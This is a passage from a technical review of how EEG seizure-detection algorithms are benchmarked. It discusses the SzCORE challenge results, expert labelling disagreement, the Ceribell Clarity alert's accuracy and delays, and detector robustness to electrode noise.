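The largest direct comparison under these rules is a competition run by Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025, *SzCORE as a benchmark*), which tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients. The recordings came from the epilepsy monitoring unit of the Filadelfia centre in Denmark, and developers never saw them. Teams could train on any other data, then submitted finished software for the organisers to run. Nineteen teams or individuals sent in 30 entries, two of which failed to work.

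Three neurophysiologists marked the recordings independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, arriving at 398 seizures. The patients were 5 to 66 years old (median 34) and wore electrodes for 18 to 98 hours. Some had portable equipment and could move around, which adds artefacts. Every patient had at least one seizure visible on both video and EEG. As with the CHB-MIT children, precision would therefore probably be lower on a ward with less strictly selected patients.

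The organisers ranked entries by event F1. These are some of the results as they published them in May 2025:

| Entry | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 45% | 43% | 1 |
| Van Gogh Detect | 39% | 42% | 36% | 3 |
| S4Seizure v2 | 30% | 42% | 34% | 2 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 27% | 31% | 14 |
| S4Seizure v1 | 49% | 27% | 30% | 7 |
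| S4Seizure v3 | 56% | 19% | 24% | 13 |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 10% | 14% | 29 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 2% | 290 |

The winner missed almost two thirds of the seizures in the average patient. Its advantage was a low false-alarm rate of 1.34 a day. The three S4Seizure entries come from one team and differ in their thresholds. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 30% to 56% and false alarms from 2 to 13 a day, while F1 fell from 34% to 24%. F1 therefore favoured higher thresholds, though ward staff worried about missed seizures might choose the lowest-ranked entry. *NeuroAtlas* avoids this dependence on one setting by averaging over false-alarm rates.

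The algorithms mostly made different false alarms. For 91% of the false detections, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms marked the same stretch, which suggests that most of the errors didn't come from a few artefacts that misled many algorithms. Only one seizure was missed by all 28 algorithms, so software could detect the others that the winner missed. Combining several algorithms might therefore remove many false alarms, though the challenge didn't test this.

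Developers had expected much better results. ConvNet had a reported F1 of 80–90% but scored 2% in the challenge. Random Forest fell from 80% to 6%, STORM from 76% to 2% and DeepSOZ-HEM from 68% to 31%. Each team had chosen the data for its earlier figure, often a held-out part of the collection it had trained on, so the drops combine the effects of new patients, rarer seizures and possibly different scoring.

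The organisers also ran the openly available entries on other collections. On SeizeIT1, another set of continuous recordings from a monitoring unit, the winner had an F1 of 36%, close to its revised Filadelfia score of 32%. The algorithms also ranked in a similar order on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.82. On the Siena recordings, where seizures take up a larger share of the time, eventNet had an F1 of 53%, compared with 14% at Filadelfia. The rank correlation with Filadelfia was 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for the Temple University collection, whose curators selected recordings around events. The algorithm that performs best on curated recordings may therefore not be the best one for a ward.

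### Averages that hide patients

SzCORE's scorer adds up the counts within each patient, calculates that patient's scores and then averages them over patients. Another option is to pool all patients' counts first. Suppose a detector finds 27 of one patient's 30 seizures and misses the only seizure in each of two other patients. Pooled sensitivity is 27/32 = 84%, while the average over patients is 30%. The pooled figure is the share of all seizures found. The average is closer to what a new patient can expect, but it can count a single seizure in one patient as much as 30 in another.

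Results for individual patients can also differ greatly from the average. Dan and colleagues found that all five top-ranked algorithms had an F1 of zero for 15 of the 65 patients, so none of the five detected a single seizure in any of them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second good detector would work for patients on whom the first one fails.

When the organisers ranked the 28 algorithms separately for each patient and averaged the ranks, the overall winner came ninth, and HySEIZa v1, sixth by F1, came first. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, so the ranking doesn't show that HySEIZa v1 is better, but it suggests that the overall winner owed its position to very good results in some patients and did poorly in others.

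### Why the winner's precision fell from 45% to 29%

The challenge winner's published precision fell from 45% in May 2025 to 29% in Dan and colleagues' version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, and its F1 fell from 43% to 32%. Sensitivity stayed at 37% and false alarms at 1.34 a day, so the detector's output evidently hadn't changed.

The likely cause is a rule for silent patients. If a detector marks nothing in a patient, it has no true or false detections, and precision is 0/0, which is undefined. The later version sets it to zero. If the earlier one left such patients out of the average, then the winner must have been silent in about 23 of the 65:

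45% × 42/65 = 29%

Allowing for rounding, 22 to 24 patients with no detections would account for the whole fall in precision. That many is plausible for such a cautious detector, which found nothing in at least the 15 patients on whom all the leading algorithms failed.

However, the rule doesn't fully explain the new F1. The earlier F1 of 43% can't have come from the two published averages, which give 2 × 37 × 45 / (37 + 45) = 40.6%. It is also too high to be an average of individual F1 scores over all the same patients, so it too must have left some patients out. Restoring 23 patients with an F1 of zero would lower it to about 28%, but the later version has 32%. The new averages give 2 × 37 × 29 / (37 + 29) = 32.5%, which matches within rounding. The organisers therefore probably also changed how they averaged F1. Confirming this would require the winner's counts for each patient.

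Both precision figures are defensible. The 45% describes only patients in whom the detector marked something, and is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a mark is likely to be real. The 29% also penalises the detector for marking nothing in patients who had seizures, although sensitivity already does that. Pooling the marks from all patients gives a rough precision of 38%, between the two figures. At 1.34 false alarms a day, 4,360 hours of recording would contain about 243 false alarms, and detecting 37% of 398 seizures would give about 147 true detections. This estimate assumes that patients with long recordings or many seizures had typical results.

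### Comparing scores across studies

The organisers compared their winner with the best Neureka entry from 2020, which had a sensitivity of about 12% at 1.44 false alarms a day, and concluded that there had been tangible progress. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Neureka used time-aligned scores, and when Shah and colleagues rescored its best system by counting any overlap with a real seizure as a detection, sensitivity rose from 11% to 23%, with fewer than one false alarm a day. SzCORE's tolerances are even more lenient. The recordings also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap reflects better algorithms.

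In 2021 Johannes Koren's group tested three commercial software packages on recordings from 81 patients in long-term monitoring. Average sensitivity ranged from 68% to 81%. Encevis 1.7 had a sensitivity of 78% with 0.2 false alarms an hour, about five a day, and Persyst 13 had 81% with 0.9 an hour, about 22 a day. No challenge entry came close to the Encevis result. The entries with sensitivities of 56% to 60% had 13 to 20 false alarms a day. Koren's group used different recordings and slightly more permissive scoring, which may account for part of Encevis's advantage.

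In the challenge report, the commercial package Encevis has an F1 of 44.1%. The winning algorithm's F1 was originally 43% but was later revised to 32%, 12 points below Encevis. The abstract of the 2026 version still states that the best algorithm surpasses prior methods. On these figures, that isn't true of Encevis, though running both on the same recordings could change the result.

The same software can also score differently in different studies. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* cites 0.5 false alarms an hour for Persyst 13 in one evaluation and 0.9 in another, by Koren's group. For the later Persyst 14, it cites similar sensitivity with 0.04 false alarms an hour, or about one a day. In *Systematic comparison of Commercial seizure detection Software*, Koren, Colabrese and colleagues have since compared Persyst 14 with Encevis 2.0 on 6,826 hours of recording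 from 80 patients, with 912 seizures. They tested several sensitivity settings, which makes it easier to tell a better detector from one that is set to be less sensitive.

Rebuilding published algorithms is another way to check their developers' figures. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* identified 19 papers on detectors trained on public data and meant for any patient, then rebuilt three of the detectors. Their scores under SzCORE differed substantially from the published ones. Sensitivity was above 90%, but precision was only 10–40%. In the challenge, every entry with a sensitivity above 90% had a precision of about 1%. The benchmark's results also varied between data collections, which the paper links to how often seizures occurred in each. Seizure frequency may also explain much of the difference in precision between the benchmark and the challenge.

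Even studies that follow SzCORE don't always calculate their scores the same way. *RobustSeiz* (2026), which tests how detectors cope with noise and changed recording conditions, uses SzCORE's software but pools counts over each collection, and says its values aren't directly comparable with the challenge's. *EEGAgentBench* uses its own code to calculate what it calls a "SzCORE-style" score, and gives an F1 of zero to a model that finds no seizures. *LookAroundNet* (2026), a detector that uses the EEG on either side of each segment, reports averages over five separately trained copies, although a hospital would install only one.

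The organisers have turned the challenge into a permanent platform. Developers submit packaged software through Dan and colleagues' public code repository, and the platform automatically runs it, scores it and updates a results page. This removes most differences in scoring code and lets a new detector run on the same recordings as older detectors. Scoring still follows the SzCORE rules, so a late or fragmentary detection counts as a seizure found.

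## What if experts disagree about what counts as a seizure?

SzCORE's scoring rules treat the experts' marks as correct. But the three neurophysiologists who labelled the challenge recordings had to resolve their disagreements by discussion. Three other experts might have agreed on different marks, which would have changed every detector's score.

### Patterns between seizure and non-seizure

Many disagreements concern the ictal–interictal continuum, a range of EEG patterns that resemble a seizure without clearly being one ("ictal" means belonging to a seizure). These patterns include periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that recur at nearly regular intervals, and rhythmic delta activity, which is a run of similar slow waves. Periodic discharges count as a seizure if they occur more than 2.5 times a second, but at 2.3 times a second they count only if they evolve, so two careful readers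 can label the same page differently.

Fornari Caprara and colleagues therefore keep these patterns separate from confirmed seizures. To classify one, a doctor may need to know the patient's history, watch how the pattern changes over hours, and sometimes see whether it responds to treatment, but experts who label recordings for a detector test usually have only the EEG.

Studies of Clarity, Ceribell's detection software, classify such recordings as "highly epileptiform patterns". Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, define these patterns as abnormal activity that does not fully meet the criteria for a seizure, and add that some patients with them might benefit from antiseizure drugs. An alert on such a recording counts as false but may still be useful.

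### How closely experts agree

In *Seizure Detection*, Scheuer, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had three experts and two algorithms mark seizures in 120 long recordings from epilepsy monitoring units. They treated one expert's marks as correct, calculated another's sensitivity and false-positive rate against them, and repeated this for every pair. They scored each algorithm against each expert in the same way, without combining the experts' marks into one reference standard.

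The experts agreed only modestly with one another, though they marked few false positives. Persyst 14 had a sensitivity of 78.2% with 1.0 false positives a day, which was statistically no worse than the experts. The other algorithm did not match the experts. Two of the six authors, including the first, worked for Persyst.

Researchers often summarise agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

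Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers. It equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more readers. *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG* (Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare three experts' readings of newborn EEG.

The Helsinki recordings that Kljajic and colleagues analysed show why agreement between experts needs to be corrected for chance. The three experts disagreed on only 8.6% of the samples, so pairs of experts agreed on 94% on average. But most samples contained no seizure, so pairs would have agreed on 74–78% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.74 to 0.78.

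Agreement can be much lower. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) cites a kappa of 0.34 between pairs of experts identifying seizures in a large dataset. Readers also differ when they count seizures. *Pitfalls of using video‐EEG for a trial endpoint in children* describes a trial for children under four that required at least two focal seizures on a recording. Local investigators judged that the first seven recordings met this threshold, but the trial's central reader agreed about only two.

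### How the labelling rule changes the score

A tester with marks from three experts has to decide which samples count as seizure. In 1,000 samples with the Helsinki proportions, all three experts mark 98 as seizure, none marks 816 of them, and they disagree on the other 86. Suppose that 43 of those 86 have two votes for seizure and 43 have one. A detector marks 95 of the 98 samples with three votes, 25 of the 43 with two, 15 of the 43 with one, and 8 of the 816 with none.

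| What counts as seizure | Seizure samples | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one expert marked it | 184 | 73% | 99.0% | 94% |
| A majority marked it | 141 | 85% | 97.3% | 84% |
| All three marked it; split samples count as non-seizure | 98 | 97% | 94.7% | 66% |
| All three marked it; split samples left out | 98 | 97% | 99.0% | 92% |

The detector's output is the same in every row. The last rule looks best because it removes the samples that are hardest to classify. *Accuracy of Clarity Machine Learning Algorithm in Detecting Status Epilepticus* used this rule, keeping only the 164 recordings on which three readers agreed. Clarity's precision was 70%, compared with 16% to 53% in the larger company-linked studies that kept disputed recordings. Status epilepticus was also more common in those 164 recordings, which explains part of the difference.

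Adding experts makes the strict rules stricter, because each new reader may disagree. A panel can instead discuss its differences until it reaches consensus, as the SzCORE challenge's readers did. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as a short seizure that one reader overlooked. But the final labels don't show which events were doubtful, so a tester who publishes only those labels hides how much the score depends on judgement calls.

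### Replacing one expert with the detector

The multi-rater test, sometimes called a multi-rater Turing test, does not require a single set of correct labels. The tester calculates Fleiss' kappa for the experts, then replaces one expert's marks with the detector's and calculates it again. The tester repeats this for each expert and averages the changes. If kappa falls on average, the detector disagrees with the experts more than they disagree with one another. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the patients gives a confidence interval for the average change.

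Kljajic and colleagues compared several tests of expert-level performance and recommend checking the experts' kappa against the average kappa when the detector replaces one of them. If the three experts in the 1,000-sample example each mark the same amount of seizure, their kappa is 0.76. With the detector in place of one expert, the average is 0.78. The detector passes because it agrees with an expert on 95% of samples on average, slightly more often than two experts agree with each other. Yet its precision could be anything from 66% to 94%, depending on the labelling rule.

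A detector passes more easily when the experts disagree a lot, so a result means little without the experts' own kappa. In a small study, the interval for the change in kappa can also be so wide that it includes zero even for a poor detector. The tester should therefore set the largest acceptable fall in kappa beforehand and check that the whole interval rules out a larger fall. Kappa also gives all disagreements equal weight, so a detector could miss a seizure that all three experts marked and make up for it by agreeing with them on ordinary EEG.

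Persyst staff reported that their software detected spikes, brief discharges between seizures, as well as experts did. In response, Westover, Halford and Bianchi (2017) discussed what passing such a test should mean. Some newer studies compare software with a larger group of experts. Jing (2023) compared SPaRCNet, a network that classifies seizures and seizure-like patterns, with 20 experts. On ROC analysis, it did better than 20% to 75% of them, depending on the pattern. Software described as "expert level" can therefore still do worse than most experts on some patterns.

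### Clarity and the 90% alert

Expert disagreement matters a lot for Clarity, which bedside staff use when no EEG reader is available. The software divides the signal from Ceribell's headband into ten-second segments. For each one, it measures features such as the signal's strength, shape, regularity and correlation between channels, then classifies the segment as seizure or non-seizure. Every ten seconds, it updates the seizure burden, which is the percentage of the last 30 segments, or five minutes, that it classified as seizure. A burden of 10% means three positive segments. At 90%, or 27 segments, the device alerts staff to suspected status epilepticus.

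This measure doesn't exactly match the clinical definition. A patient who has a three-minute seizure every 15 minutes is in seizure 20% of the time, which meets the EEG criteria for status epilepticus, but the five-minute burden never exceeds 60%. Newer software, which the FDA cleared separately, also applies the ten-minute and one-hour criteria directly.

Kamousi, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements in a Machine-Learning Algorithm for Detecting Status Epilepticus*, ran version 6.0 on 665 stored recordings from 11 hospitals. At least two epileptologists labelled each recording without seeing the software's output, and a third joined if they disagreed. The results for the 90% alert were as follows:

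| | Experts: status epilepticus | Experts: no status epilepticus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| **No alert** | 1 | 628 | 629 |
| **Total** | 20 | 645 | 665 |

Sensitivity was 95% (19/20) and specificity was 97% (628/645), but precision was only 53% (19/36). The previous version had the same sensitivity, a specificity of 94% and a precision of 32%. Halving the false alerts raised specificity by only three percentage points but precision by 21.

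*Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*, published by the American Academy of Neurology, had six authors, five of whom worked for Ceribell. The sixth, Josef Parvizi of Stanford, owned stock in the company and had received between $100,000 and $499,999 from it for serving on an advisory or safety board, according to the academy's 2026 disclosures.

Karunakaran, Gupta and colleagues, all Ceribell employees, tested version 7 of Clarity on 1,148 recordings in *Performance of Clarity, an Automated Seizure Detection Algorithm* (2024). Sensitivity and specificity were again 95% and 97%, but precision was 39%. It was lower than in the earlier study almost entirely because status epilepticus was less common, occurring in 1.8% of recordings rather than 3.0%.

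### Are the false alerts errors?

Of the 17 false alerts in the 665-recording study, 15 were on recordings with highly epileptiform patterns (12% of such recordings), one was on a recording with shorter seizures, and only one was among the 500 recordings without epileptiform activity. The alert therefore responds to EEG that also looks like a seizure to experts.

Other company-linked studies allow the same check. *Evaluating the Performance of Clarity AI Algorithm in Measuring Seizure Burden* (Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,340 recordings, and Alsherbini and colleagues analysed 604, probably a subset of those. Both studies counted meeting the newer ten-minute or one-hour criteria as an alert, which may have added false alerts.

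| Recordings | Status epilepticus | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | False alerts with seizures or highly epileptiform patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 (2020) | 9 | 9 | 24 | 27% | 21 (88%) |
| 665 (2023) | 20 | 19 | 17 | 53% | 16 (94%) |
| 1,148 (2024) | 21 | 20 | 31 | 39% | 24 (77%) |
| 1,340 (2025) | 25 | 24 | 69 | 26% | 58 (84%) |
| 604 (2026) | 8 | 7 | 36 | 16% | 20 (56%) |

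Alsherbini and colleagues argue that 34 of their 36 false alerts were not "erroneous alarms in any clinically meaningful sense", because the EEG was abnormal. But by their account, the EEG showed only significant slowing in 13 of the 34. Slowing is common in sedated or very ill patients and doesn't by itself suggest a seizure. The 20 alerts on seizures or highly epileptiform patterns were more plausibly useful.

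Even these alerts are useful only if staff respond appropriately. If an alert leads a nurse to call a neurologist, a patient with fast periodic discharges gets an expert review that may well be needed. But if it leads directly to a sedating drug, the same patient may get a treatment the expert would have advised against. The workflow that Kamousi and colleagues suggested in 2020 allows both responses. It recommends urgent treatment followed by urgent EEG review when a doctor strongly suspects seizures and the burden exceeds 90%, but puts the review first when suspicion is low.

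*AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital* (Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a ward that used a similar protocol. Among 166 patients, the software correctly flagged the only one with nonconvulsive status epilepticus and raised five false alerts. Doctors, with advice from neurology, treated the patients who had seizures, fast periodic discharges or other patterns on the continuum. The Ceribell-funded study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patients benefited.

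The alert is also a poor way to search for highly epileptiform patterns, because it missed 113 of the 128 recordings with them in the 665-recording study. In patients at lower risk, false alerts may have more ordinary causes. *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm* (Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues, 2025), a study done without outside funding, reviewed 83 recordings from a community hospital. At least 39 of the patients were awake and in their normal mental state. False detections above 90% occurred when the background contained large slow waves, and those between 20% and 90% came from blinking, chewing and faulty electrode signals.

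### Ruling out at 10% and ruling in at 90%

The AccuRASE study compared different cutoffs on 235 consecutive recordings from Yale New Haven Hospital and two affiliated hospitals. Three blinded reviewers labelled them, and two had to agree. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

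| Seizure burden | Recordings flagged | Status epilepticus found | Definite or possible status epilepticus found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 54 | 6 of 7 | 21 of 24 |
| Above 90% | 9 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 24 |

With the 10% cutoff, the software left 181 recordings unflagged, and only one of them showed definite status epilepticus. The negative predictive value was 99%, though answering "no" for every patient would have been right 97% of the time. Precision was only 11%, too low to justify treatment based on a flag alone. With the 90% cutoff, three of the nine flagged recordings showed definite status epilepticus and another four showed possible status epilepticus. This supports Luo and colleagues' advice to call a neurologist at once after a high reading. However, a reading below 90% can't exclude the condition, because four of the seven definite cases had readings in that range.

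The 90% cutoff found only 43% of the seven definite cases here, compared with 95% in the 665-recording study. Even with so few cases, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in definition may explain much of it. AccuRASE's reviewers used the 2021 criteria, under which repeated shorter seizures can amount to status epilepticus without filling any five-minute period. In their 2020 study, Kamousi and colleagues counted only long single seizures, which the alert is designed to catch.

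A low reading is also weaker evidence against seizures in general than against status epilepticus. In *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*, a later analysis of the 1,340 recordings, Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues tested version 8. Of the 76 recordings with seizures of any length, a 10% cutoff missed nine. A 1% cutoff missed only three but also flagged about 330 recordings without seizures.

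The software also needs a readable signal. Fratangelo, Lolli and colleagues (2025) report in *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* that 29% of the AccuRASE recordings became uninterpretable, typically after about two hours and 20 minutes. At Shivamurthy and colleagues' hospital, artefact and poor electrode contact kept the software from producing any output during one patient's seizure.

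### When five to seven experts read the same recordings

Alsherbini and colleagues examined how the choice of experts affects Clarity's score. Five experts read all 604 recordings, and two more read 382 of them. None had clinical information about the patients. Each expert classified each recording as a whole and decided whether it met the criteria for status epilepticus. Five of the authors worked for Ceribell, which owns the expert reviews.

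The experts gave the same overall classification about 70% of the time. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.67 to 0.68 on Gwet's AC1, which is less prone than kappa to fall when a condition is rare. That figure covers all categories, including the many normal or slow recordings. Judgements about status epilepticus varied much more. Compared with the whole group's majority judgement, one expert identified only 12.5% of the cases, with a specificity of 100%, while another identified all of them, with a specificity of 86%. These two experts evidently had very different thresholds for calling the same activity status epilepticus.

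By that majority, eight recordings showed status epilepticus. Clarity found seven of them, with a specificity of 93.9%. Because each expert's own vote had helped decide the majority, Alsherbini and colleagues compared Clarity with the experts by leaving out one expert at a time and scoring both that expert and Clarity against the majority of the others. The experts' median sensitivity was then 60% and Clarity's was 100%, but the experts had the higher specificity, at 98.7% against 93.5%. Clarity may have a lower threshold, like the expert who found every case but also marked many recordings that the others did not, so these results don't show that it is a better reader.

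Hospitals and regulators often rely on a majority vote of three experts. Across every possible panel of three from the five experts, the number of recordings labeled as status epilepticus ranged from 4 to 18. Clarity flagged the same 43 recordings regardless of the panel, so even if it had found every case, its precision could not have exceeded 9% with the strictest panel or 42% with the most lenient.

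At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 recordings, but only two of these showed status epilepticus. Clarity found both and raised 28 false alerts on these clear cases, so disagreement among experts can't account for most of its false alerts in this study. Two cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity. Clarity gives consistent output for the same EEG, which human readers may not, but Alsherbini and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help if the output is consistently wrong.

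### Seizures that Clarity missed after cardiac arrest

Villamar, Ayub and Koenig, who listed no financial tie to Ceribell in AAN's 2023 disclosures, evaluated Clarity in *Automated Seizure Detection in Patients with Cardiac Arrest* (2023). They reviewed the recordings of all 21 patients who had Ceribell monitoring after cardiac arrest in one Rhode Island intensive care unit between June 2021 and March 2022. Four patients had multiple seizures, including two with status epilepticus. Clarity showed a seizure burden of 0% throughout all four recordings, even on pages with definite seizures.

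Four patients are too few for a precise estimate, but chance is unlikely to explain why Clarity missed all four. In Kamousi and colleagues' 2020 study, Clarity detected 88% of patients with seizures at the 10% cutoff. At that rate, the probability of missing all four would be about 2 in 10,000. Clarity probably performed much worse in these patients than in the broader group.

In *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* (2023), Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, who include some of the software's developers, replied that they had designed Clarity to alert staff to a high seizure burden, not to label each seizure. That could explain why brief seizures triggered no alert, but it doesn't explain a reading of 0% during status epilepticus. They also pointed out that muscle activity, shivering and faint, fluctuating seizures make EEG after cardiac arrest hard for both experts and software to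 read, and that Clarity had performed correctly on hundreds of other recordings at the same institution. This is a fair argument against applying the result to all patients, and also against applying the high negative predictive values from mixed groups to patients after cardiac arrest.

Villamar's group tested version 4.0. The developers reported that version 6.0 did better on two of the missed cases, and showed one in which the burden now rose during the seizures. But they also said they regularly retrain the software on cases it has missed, so improvement on those recordings is weaker evidence than a test on new patients. Fornari Caprara and colleagues say version 7.0 is more sensitive after cardiac arrest, but give no figure for those patients. Until someone measures that sensitivity, a 0% reading is not enough to rule out seizures in a patient who remains comatose after cardiac arrest,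 and an expert still needs to read the EEG.

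## How soon must a detection come to be useful?

A detector can find every seizure and still alert staff too late for them to do anything about it. The usual measure of lateness is onset delay, the time from the start of the experts' mark to the start of the detector's:

onset delay = start of detection − marked start of seizure

If several detections match one seizure, *RobustSeiz* uses the earliest. A negative delay means the detector's mark begins before the experts' mark. The tolerable delay depends on how long the seizure lasts and what has to happen after the alarm.

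### From seizure to treatment

After the software detects a seizure, someone has to notice the alarm, someone who can read EEG has to check it, a doctor has to order a drug, and a nurse has to give it. Onset delay doesn't include these steps, which usually take much longer than detection.

Williams, Banwell and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of an ICU EEG monitoring pathway on timeliness of therapeutic intervention*, measured the time from the start of an electrographic seizure to the first drug in critically ill children. The median was 139 minutes. The hospital then introduced a standard procedure, trained its staff and simplified communication, and the median fell to 64 minutes. After these changes, the median time was 31 minutes from the start of the seizure to the doctor's order and 30 minutes from the order to the drug.

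The timeline below compares two detectors in a chain of about that length. The order and dose times roughly follow Williams and colleagues, but the steps between alarm and order are invented.

| Step | Slower detector | Faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure starts | 0 min 0 s | 0 min 0 s |
| Alarm sounds | 0 min 26 s | 0 min 8 s |
| Nurse notices it, 3 minutes later | 3 min 26 s | 3 min 8 s |
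| EEG reader confirms it, 20 minutes later | 23 min 26 s | 23 min 8 s |
| Doctor orders a drug, 8 minutes later | 31 min 26 s | 31 min 8 s |
| Nurse gives it, 30 minutes later | 61 min 26 s | 61 min 8 s |

The faster detector saves 18 seconds out of an hour. If the EEG reader took 10 minutes instead of 20, that would save 33 times as much time. If the reader checks alarms only once an hour, they would see both detectors' alarms at the same check 99.5% of the time.

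A detector can save far more time on seizures that nobody has noticed. If a specialist reviews the EEG every 12 hours, a seizure goes unseen for six hours on average. An alarm that staff answer removes most of that delay, whether it takes 8 seconds or 26 to sound. Such delays are common even in monitored patients. *Neonatal Seizure Management* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2022) examined 154 newborns whose EEG showed seizures. Once the seizures began, 74 of them waited more than two hours for a dose of antiseizure medication.

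For patients who fall ill outside hospital, the EEG often starts too late to influence the first dose. *Treatment delay in status epilepticus* reports a median of 40 minutes from onset to the first drug, but 5 hours and 11 minutes to the start of EEG in the 44 patients with a recorded time. Luo and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which emergency patients waited a median of 242 minutes for a conventional EEG and about an hour for a rapid one. They credit the difference mainly to the faster hardware rather than to the AI that analyses the signal.

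A detection delay of seconds matters when seizures are short. In the newborns Pavel and colleagues studied, a typical seizure lasted about 104 seconds. If the alarm sounds after 26 seconds and the nurse takes 90 seconds to reach the cot, a seizure of that length will have ended. Such delays also matter for implanted devices that respond to a seizure with electrical stimulation, because no one has to act between detection and stimulation.

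### Late and early detections that both count as hits

Overlap scoring does not show these differences. A detection that starts in the last seconds of a seizure, or shortly after its end under SzCORE's tolerances, counts as much as a prompt one. A detection that starts four minutes before the seizure and runs into its first second also counts as much. Such an early detection may reflect a real change in the EEG that the experts judged too faint to count, or it may be a false alarm that happened to be under way when the seizure began.

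*RobustSeiz*, published in September 2026, measured onset delay for four detectors on three public collections: Temple University, Siena and CHB-MIT. It paired a detector with a collection only if the detector had never trained on the recordings used for the test and could use their electrode layout, which left eight pairs. Three of the detectors mostly started late, with median delays of 8 to 26 seconds across the collections. The fourth, EventNet, mostly started early. These are the results on the Temple recordings, which contained 340 seizures under SzCORE's counting rules:

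| Detector | Length of EEG analysed at once | Seizures found | Median onset delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 60 s | 195 | 9 s |
| EEGNet | 4 s | 196 | 13 s |
| EEGWaveNet | 4 s | 161 | 14 s |
| EventNet | 120 s | 219 | −8 s |

EventNet marked the start of the seizure earlier than the experts did in 62% of its Temple detections and 85% of its Siena detections. This probably results more from its design than from any ability to foresee seizures. EventNet predicts the centre and length of each seizure, so overestimating the length makes the start too early. If it predicted the centre of a 60-second seizure correctly but gave a length of 76 seconds, the start would be eight seconds too early.

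Live alarms could also come considerably later than the delays in the table suggest, because those delays describe where the marks begin in a finished recording. Software that waits for 120 seconds of EEG before analysing it can add up to two minutes to the alarm time, and SeizureTransformer's 60-second windows can add up to a minute. Overlapping windows would shorten these waits. SeizureTransformer and EEGNet also scale each channel by its variation over the whole recording, which a bedside device can't know in advance.

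A test with added noise suggests that some early hits are accidental. When the Temple recordings contained random noise as strong as the EEG, EventNet found 13% more seizures, and its median mark began about 28 seconds before the experts', compared with eight seconds without the noise. Its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.57. Noise that strong is unlikely to make seizures easier to recognise, so some of the additional hits were probably false detections that overlapped a seizure by chance.

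### Fewer false alarms, later alarms

The example detector in the section on specificity works in ten-second windows. Requiring several positive windows in a row reduced its false alarms, but it also delays its true alarms.

Suppose that it recognises 95% of the windows in a clear seizure and 60% of those in a faint one, and that each seizure starts at the beginning of a window. If its chance of success is p in each window, independently of the others, the average number of windows until it has k successes in a row is:

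(1 − pᵏ) / [(1 − p) × pᵏ]

| | One positive window | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 20 | 6 |
| Average time to alarm, clear seizure | 11 s | 33 s |
| Average time to alarm, faint seizure | 17 s | 91 s |
| Chance of an alarm during a 60-second faint seizure | over 99% | 48% |

The average times assume that the seizure lasts long enough for the alarm to sound. The exact figures would differ in real EEG, where neighbouring windows resemble each other. But when a seizure is hard to recognise, the rule can still add much more than 20 seconds, because one missed window restarts the count. It also turns some late detections into misses.

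Developers sometimes report computing time as "latency", which is easy to confuse with onset delay. Mehrabi and colleagues report a latency of about 1.2 milliseconds for each half-second window. However, they require ten positive windows for an alarm. Since a new window starts every quarter of a second, those ten take at least 2.75 seconds to accumulate, over 2,000 times the reported latency.

The 90% alert in Ceribell's Clarity software has a much longer built-in delay. It needs 27 positive ten-second segments, or 4.5 minutes of seizure, so a four-minute seizure can't trigger it. If the software detects only 80% of the segments in a long seizure, the burden will stay around 80% and the alert may come very late or never.

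Part of this delay is reasonable, since the alert is meant for status epilepticus and a nonconvulsive seizure meets that definition only after ten minutes. But Luo and colleagues advise giving the first drug within five to ten minutes of onset, which leaves little time for the remaining steps. They also say that fitting the headband takes about five minutes. If the patient is already seizing when staff decide to use it, the alert comes at least nine and a half minutes after that decision. A 10% alert needs only 30 seconds of detected seizure, but it causes many more false alarms.

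### What poor electrode contact does to detection and delay

*RobustSeiz* also tested the detectors under simulated recording problems. Electrodes that dry out or lose contact with the skin add slow voltage changes to the signal. With the strongest simulated contact noise, peaking at 200 microvolts, SeizureTransformer's sensitivity on the Temple recordings fell from 0.57 to 0.06 and EEGNet's from 0.58 to 0.03. Both also produced only 4% of their usual number of false alarms, so to ward staff the failure would look like a night without seizures.

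The cause lies in how the two detectors prepare the signal. They divide each channel by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the voltage varies, so that strong and weak recordings end up on the same scale. Contact noise increases that variation. The seizure therefore reaches the network at a reduced size:

remaining share of the seizure signal = standard deviation of the EEG / standard deviation of the EEG plus noise

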